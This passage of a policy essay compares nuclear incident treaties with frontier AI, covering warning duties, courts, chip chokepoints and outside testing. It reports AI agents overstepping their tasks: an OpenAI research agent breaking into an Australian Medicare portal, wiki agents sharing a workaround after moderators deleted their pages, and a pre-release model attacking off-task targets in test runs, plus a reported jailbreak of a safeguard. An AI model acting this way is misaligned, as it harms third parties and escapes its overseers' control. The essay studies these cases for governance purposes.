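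OpenAI's email contained much of what the content clause would require. It described how the agent got in, what the agent read and the test file it created, and offered a briefing with supporting evidence. The problem was when and where the company sent it. The 1986 convention deals with incomplete information by requiring a short notice first and details later, and Kwon's lesson about partial information supports the same approach.

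A notice about a cyber incident can itself be dangerous, because a description of a flaw in a server helps attackers break into it. Weather data from Chernobyl would not have helped anyone sabotage another reactor. The first notice of a cyber incident should therefore go only to the affected state, and other governments should get the technical details once the owner has fixed the flaw. Governments that use the same software may need a general warning before then.

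Nuclear operators normally answer to a regulator, which can tell the government about an accident, but an AI developer often learns of an incident first, and its government may know nothing. Sending every warning through the government would add a delay, as happened after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, when officials at first sent Moscow reassuring reports. Relying only on companies to give warnings would leave the developer's home state with no responsibility if they stayed silent. A treaty could make each government require its developers to warn foreign victims directly and send the government a copy.

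The developer's home state should have the notification duty even if the model runs in a data centre elsewhere, because that state is best placed to demand the company's records.

The clause naming a **recipient** is the easiest to copy. The email to Services Australia waited almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, although the agency also had a round-the-clock security centre. It then took more than a week to reach the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute. A contact point like the one each party must name under the 1986 convention would have avoided much of this delay. UN members already have a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents, opened in 2024, which they could extend to AI.

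AI has no equivalent of the IAEA to pass on warnings, check rumours and help countries without their own experts. Until governments create one or give the job to an existing body, a small state might receive a technical notice it cannot interpret.

### Could Australia have found the break-in itself?

Fallout lands on other countries' measuring stations whether or not the source state cooperates, which gives exposed states some check on what it reports.

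Australia had no such check. Its systems did not detect the break-in, and Albanese said investigators would ask why. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the break-in might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. The agent left traces on the server, but Services Australia went through its logs to confirm what the agent had done only after the email alerted it.

Outsiders sometimes find such traces on their own. Fortune (2026), citing the researchers' findings, reported that moderators of the German wiki began deleting the agents' pages in June and that an agent then posted a workaround for the others. The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from web addresses connected with OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that staff had learned of it and shut the agents down. The researchers could piece this together because the agents were writing on a public website.

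A dangerous model that a company uses internally may leave no trace outside the company, so other governments would depend on the company, its home state or a whistleblower to tell them. A treaty would therefore need some way to detect unreported incidents, such as access for independent evaluators, although the 1986 convention managed without one.

### Near misses and the fear of punishment

The 1986 convention does not cover a near miss unless radioactive material has escaped or is likely to. For AI, reports of near misses may be the most useful, because there have been no catastrophes to learn from. An agent that tries to enter a hospital network and fails does no damage, but other developers would want to know what it tried.

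Companies have little reason to volunteer reports of incidents and near misses if the reports can be used against them. The Australian review suggested protecting developers and others who disclose them, on the model of the country's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information that a company gives it about a cyberattack. It also asked officials to consider a new crime of failing to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by an AI model. The two ideas can work together only if reporting an incident promptly really protects the company, or if hiding one carries a much heavier penalty than reporting it.

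The problem is harder across borders, because a developer could admit an incident to one government and be prosecuted by another. After OpenAI's email, Australia looked into whether the company had committed a crime. The Australian Federal Police later said they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Another country might be more willing to prosecute. A treaty could bar governments from using a notice as evidence against the company that sent it, but still let them prosecute on other evidence.

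States exposed to an AI incident may also want to keep details secret. While Services Australia was still investigating, its security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to comment publicly without the agency's consent. He had some reason to, since publicity could attract other attackers before the agency had checked its systems. The Australian government later withheld the full review, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Confidential notices would make both companies and governments more willing to share information, but the public would learn less about how often models misbehave.

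Military AI would probably stay outside such a treaty. States kept nuclear weapons out of the binding part of the 1986 convention on national security grounds, and the same objection would apply at least as strongly to the AI systems that armed forces use now.

### When the harm arrives before the warning

The fallout from Chernobyl took a day or more to reach Sweden, which left time for a warning. An AI agent can finish attacking a hospital's network before anyone at its developer notices. In November the Australian home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between discovering a software flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. He may have been simplifying, but official advice describes the same trend. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warned in June that assumptions about cyber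 risk can become outdated within months. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that a government advisory described AI as cutting attack times from days to hours.

The new laws set much longer deadlines than Burke's ten hours: New York allows about seven times as long, and California normally allows 36 times as long. Reports filed by either deadline would arrive in time for an investigation or for other companies to learn from the incident, but too late to warn the next victim of a fast attack. To give that warning, developers would need software that automatically alerts the affected country's security centre as soon as their monitoring detects a break-in. False alarms would be common, and the software would miss any break-in that the monitoring missed. In early October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its past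 records for incidents, which gives some idea of how much it had not caught at the time.

Other dangers develop slowly enough for a human warning to help. If a criminal used a model to make a virus, health authorities would have days or weeks to prepare tests and trace contacts, much as Swedish officials could keep cows indoors after Chernobyl. Stolen model weights remain dangerous for as long as the thief can use them, so even a late warning about the theft is useful.

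Notice before a risky test would help more against the fastest attacks than notice after an accident. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. Developers could similarly warn governments before testing the hacking skills of a new model that has any connection to the internet. Such a rule would have helped little with the Medicare portal, because OpenAI had given the agent a research task and did not expect it to hack anything.

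## What leverage does an exposed state have over an AI power?

An AI power needs a reason to accept duties to exposed states and keep them. Ireland could take Britain to arbitration because both had joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and Austria had a vote on Czech entry into the European Union. No exposed state has as much leverage over the United States or China, the two leading AI powers. Some exposed states control things that AI developers need, such as the machines that make advanced chips, but withholding them could hurt the state more than the AI power.

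### Which courts could hear a case?

The United States has never joined the Convention on the Law of the Sea, so no state can use Ireland's route against it. China ratified the Convention in 1996 but, according to WIPO's *Contracting Parties/Signatories United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea China*, declared in 2006 that it did not accept compulsory procedures for any of the disputes that Article 298 lets states exclude. These include disputes over sea boundaries and military activities, but not pollution. A neighbour could therefore try to sue China over a coastal nuclear plant. A case about AI would need a link to the sea, such as an AI agent causing an oil spill by interfering with a tanker.

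China might also ignore the proceedings. In 2013 the Philippines took China to arbitration under the Convention over their South China Sea dispute. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs maintains that the case was really about territory, which the Convention does not cover, and boundaries, which China had excluded from arbitration. The arbitrators ruled largely for the Philippines in 2016, and China rejected the award.

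States can also accept the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in advance, for disputes with any other state that has done the same. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* lists 74 such states, and neither AI power is among them. The United States withdrew its acceptance in October 1985, while Nicaragua was suing it for supporting rebels. In 1972 the People's Republic of China refused to recognise the previous Chinese government's acceptance.

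In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear weapons, sued nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. Fietta's *ICJ declines jurisdiction in Marshall Islands nuclear weapons cases* explains that six of them, including the United States and China, had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction, so those cases needed their consent, which none gave. The Court then declined jurisdiction in the cases against the other three, Britain, India and Pakistan.

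Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, still accepts the Court's jurisdiction, but it excludes disputes with present or former members of the Commonwealth, such as Australia, Canada and Ireland (which left in 1949). Other states must give six months' written notice, so they could not get an urgent order against a model due for release next month. In 2017, after the Marshall Islands case, Britain also excluded most disputes about nuclear weapons. It could exclude disputes about AI too if it expected a lawsuit.

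Some treaties give the Court jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty itself. When the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction, it said it would still take part in such cases, according to *The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration, the General Compulsory*. But no such treaty deals with frontier AI. The Biological Weapons Convention would be the most relevant to an AI-assisted pathogen, but complaints under it go to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes. A state can also leave a treaty it finds inconvenient. In October 2018 the Court ordered the United States to ease some sanctions on Iran under a 1955 treaty, and the United States announced the same day that it would end the treaty.

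An exposed state could instead sue the developer in an American court. Mexico sued American gun makers in 2021 over weapons that reached its drug cartels. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the case in June 2025, because a federal law shields the gun industry from most such claims and Mexico had not shown that an exception applied. That law does not cover AI companies, but Mexico spent almost four years on a case that ended before trial.

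### What an advisory opinion could do

The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion without the consent of the United States or China. Northeastern University School of Law's *UN General Assembly Adopts Resolution Endorsing Advisory Opinion on Climate Change* (2026) describes how small states secured such a request on climate change. Law students in the Pacific began campaigning in 2019, Vanuatu led a coalition of island countries that took up the idea, and the General Assembly made the request in 2023 without objection from any state. The Court heard 96 states and gave its opinion in July 2025.

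An advisory opinion on AI could address whether the duty to prevent cross-border harm covers damage that is not environmental, and whether governments must regulate models that companies use only internally. A clear yes to both would answer the main legal objections to a claim and help exposed states in negotiations. But the Court could not award damages or order a company to stop training a model, and it would probably not assess a particular system. It also took more than two years to answer the climate question.

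An advisory opinion can still influence a powerful state. In 2019 the International Court of Justice advised that Britain should end its administration of the Chagos Islands as rapidly as possible. Britain at first dismissed the opinion as merely advisory, but in 2025, after years of diplomatic pressure, it signed a treaty to hand the islands to Mauritius.

In May 2026 the General Assembly endorsed the climate opinion by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. China voted in favour and the United States against, according to Health Policy Watch's *UN backs landmark ICJ climate crisis ruling defying US and petrostates*. Arab News' *UN votes to support strong action on climate change despite US efforts* reported that American diplomats had tried to have the resolution withdrawn. Supporters of an AI request should expect similar pressure, and perhaps Chinese opposition. They would also risk the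 Court saying that the duty protects only the environment, in which case exposed states would lose an argument they can still make today.

### Chip-making machines and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Chatham House, a London research institute, says smaller states can gain influence through this kind of specialisation. The Dutch government could, in principle, allow exports only if AI developers let foreign experts test their models.

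Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* examines how much leverage ASML gave the Netherlands in its negotiations with the United States over export controls. Evidence from former senior officials of both countries showed that ASML gave the Netherlands little leverage by itself. ASML was the most promising example, so countries in weaker positions should probably expect less.

ASML's machines contain American technology, including light sources made in San Diego, so Washington could respond to a Dutch embargo with its own. A Dutch embargo would also work slowly, because it would first hit chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea while AI developers kept using the chips they already had. The Netherlands has even less leverage over China, because it has blocked sales of these machines there since 2019, under American pressure.

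South Korea's position in memory is similar. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Restricting supply would affect AI companies sooner than a ban on new chip-making machines would, and Seoul could ask for early notice of dangerous models in return for keeping supplies open. But the Korean companies would lose sales to their American competitor, Micron, and South Korea depends on American troops for its defence. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) describes the South Korean government as instead aligning with the United States to build industrial and geopolitical leverage.

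Many governments also want to use their leverage for purposes other than safety. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends that a country find a chokepoint in the supply chain, mainly so that the United States will be reluctant to cut it off from the best models. A country that uses its chokepoint to secure access has less leverage left to bargain over testing. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* recommends keeping such leverage within alliances as a deterrent rather than using it routinely. On that advice, the Netherlands and South Korea would do better to act together and make a modest request.

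### The American order of June 2026

The fear of losing access is realistic. In June 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that governments and institutions in 15 partner countries could use Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the American government ordered the company to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5, the latest version, and Fable 5, a more limited model for the public. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for everyone, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

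The government cited national security. Anthropic understood that officials had found a way around a safeguard that stopped people from using Fable 5 to find software flaws. The company thought a "narrow potential jailbreak" did not justify withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The government later lifted the restrictions.

The order shows exposed states that the United States can retaliate by withdrawing models that foreign hospitals, banks and ministries rely on, without using tariffs or troops. But it also weakens any American claim that the government cannot control what its developers do, because it took widely used models offline within days, on evidence that the developer considered thin. If a foreign government gave Washington similar evidence of a danger abroad, Washington would find it hard to argue that it lacked the means to act.

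### Sites and power for data centres

A country that hosts a data centre has legal authority over the building. It can require security measures, record-keeping and an emergency shutdown procedure as conditions of the operating licence, and it can send its own inspectors. Ireland never had this authority over Sellafield. However, the host's authority covers only the models that run in its data centre, and hosting them may make the country a source state itself.

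Kazakhstan has cheap electricity and minerals needed for AI hardware. It is planning a "data centre valley" under an investment deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, the American chip designer. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports that Kazakhstan's AI minister joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, in June and signed up to China's World AI Cooperation Organisation three weeks later.

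The US State Department has since warned that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica if they substantively engage in initiatives that advance a competing vision. Kazakhstan could lose American chips, and a data centre without chips gives it nothing to bargain with. Developers can also choose a host that imposes fewer conditions. A host's bargaining position is strongest when a company has built an expensive site and does not yet have an alternative, but changing the terms then will make it harder to attract the next investor.

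### Coalitions at the United Nations

No single middle power can match American or Chinese AI, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that they can keep some freedom of choice by acting together. In the autumn of 2026, 20 countries and the European Union called for measures to control frontier models. Norway and Finland led the group, which included Australia, Canada, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain did not sign, although its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the UN General Assembly that Britain would lead work on a global agreement.

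A coalition can request an advisory opinion, draft a treaty and make retaliation harder, since Washington would have to punish 20 countries instead of one. It could also put safety conditions on access to its members' combined markets, although these would not cover models that companies never release. But some members hope to host data centres and others mainly want access to the best models, so an AI power can offer one of them a separate deal.

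Gideon Rachman argues in *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026) that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. Norway's success over technetium-99 gives some reason to think otherwise, although Britain had a fairly cheap way to comply. A coalition would have the best chance if it asked AI developers for something similarly cheap, such as a contact for warnings or a copy of test results.

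### What exposed states get by consent

Britain already has some of the access that other exposed states want, because its AI Security Institute tests American models before release. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that the institute had tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's filters against hacking switched off. In 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task without being asked to.

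That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to having outside evaluators work inside it, in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this. The expert talks over Temelín in 2001 are a useful comparison:

| | Temelín expert talks | UK AI Security Institute | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts? | Austria and the Czech Republic each sent their own, and the European Commission added others | The British government | A third party that the company agrees to admit |
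| What do they see? | Written evidence and the plant, but not the detailed valve tests | Models that the developer provides | The company's work, on terms it accepts |
| Who can act on the findings? | The Czech regulator, while Austria could hold up the accession talks | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer |

The British testers can run the model themselves, which gives them a clear advantage over the Austrian experts, who had to rely on other people's tests of similar valves. But the Czech Republic had promised to answer Austria's concerns, and it needed Austria's vote to join the EU. An AI developer can stop cooperating with the British institute at any time, and Britain has no similar vote to withhold.

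Other exposed states have less leverage than Britain because they see only what the institute publishes or chooses to share. They could ask for a place among the embedded evaluators, the right to submit written questions, and confidential copies of the results. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for research proposals, suggests that middle powers could serve as independent evaluators and as neutral parties that verify agreements. These roles would give the AI powers something in return, because neither the United States nor China is likely to trust the other's inspectors.

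Access that depends on consent is also easy to lose. An order like the one in June 2026, which covered all foreign nationals, would shut out foreign evaluators unless the government exempted them. A testing institute that relies on a developer's goodwill may also hesitate to publish its worst findings, although the British institute's report on Astra was unflattering.

### National security and the race with a rival

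The American government treats frontier AI as a contest. President Trump has said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and American officials accuse China of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale. China denies this and accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly. A government that sees AI this way will not readily show a foreign expert how its best model works, because what the expert learns could help a rival or expose a weapon.

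The AI power also has some reason to doubt its neighbours' motives. Many of the countries that call for safety measures also want better access to American models, a bigger share of the industry or time for their own companies to catch up. A demand for foreign inspection could serve all these aims. The Czech Republic similarly suspected Austria's motives, and Belarus suspected Lithuania's, yet outside experts or treaty bodies found some of the complaints justified. Exposed states could reduce the suspicion by asking for test results and warnings, which would be of little use to a competitor, rather than a model's weights or training methods.

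The argument that a halt would only move the danger to a rival is stronger for AI than it was for nuclear power. If Britain had closed the MOX plant in 2001, some of its customers might have bought fuel from the French plant, Melox. That would have suited Ireland, because Melox is in southern France and does not discharge into the Irish Sea. Moving AI development from California to China would not help an exposed state, because an AI agent can reach that state's hospitals from either place. The state would need similar commitments from both powers, while Austria had to bargain only with Prague.

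How much risk a halt would shift to a rival depends on how far behind the rival is. A pause of a few months changes little if the rival is years behind, but it could leave everyone worse off if the rival is close behind and less careful. This is an argument against halting development in one country, but it does not justify poor monitoring or silence after a break-in. A developer can be required to warn the victim of an attack without falling months behind a Chinese competitor.

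Nuclear power has always raised security concerns too. Sellafield began by producing plutonium for Britain's bombs, and Ireland never obtained Britain's full reviews of the terrorist threat there. But governments could usually distinguish a civil plant from a weapon, as they did in the 1986 convention. The same AI model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network, so an AI power can claim that almost any information about the model is sensitive.

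The closest nuclear parallel is therefore weapons testing. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific, which spread fallout across the region. The Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australian or New Zealand territory while it considered the case. France, which regarded the tests as a matter of national defence, refused to take part, carried on testing, and in January 1974 ended its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Later that year, under strong diplomatic pressure, France announced that it would hold no more atmospheric tests, and the Court treated this promise as binding.

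France could make that promise because it was ready to test underground. Doing so let it keep its weapons programme while sparing Australia and New Zealand further fallout from atmospheric tests. An AI power might accept a similar bargain if it could keep developing its models while moving the most dangerous tests onto computers with no outside connection.
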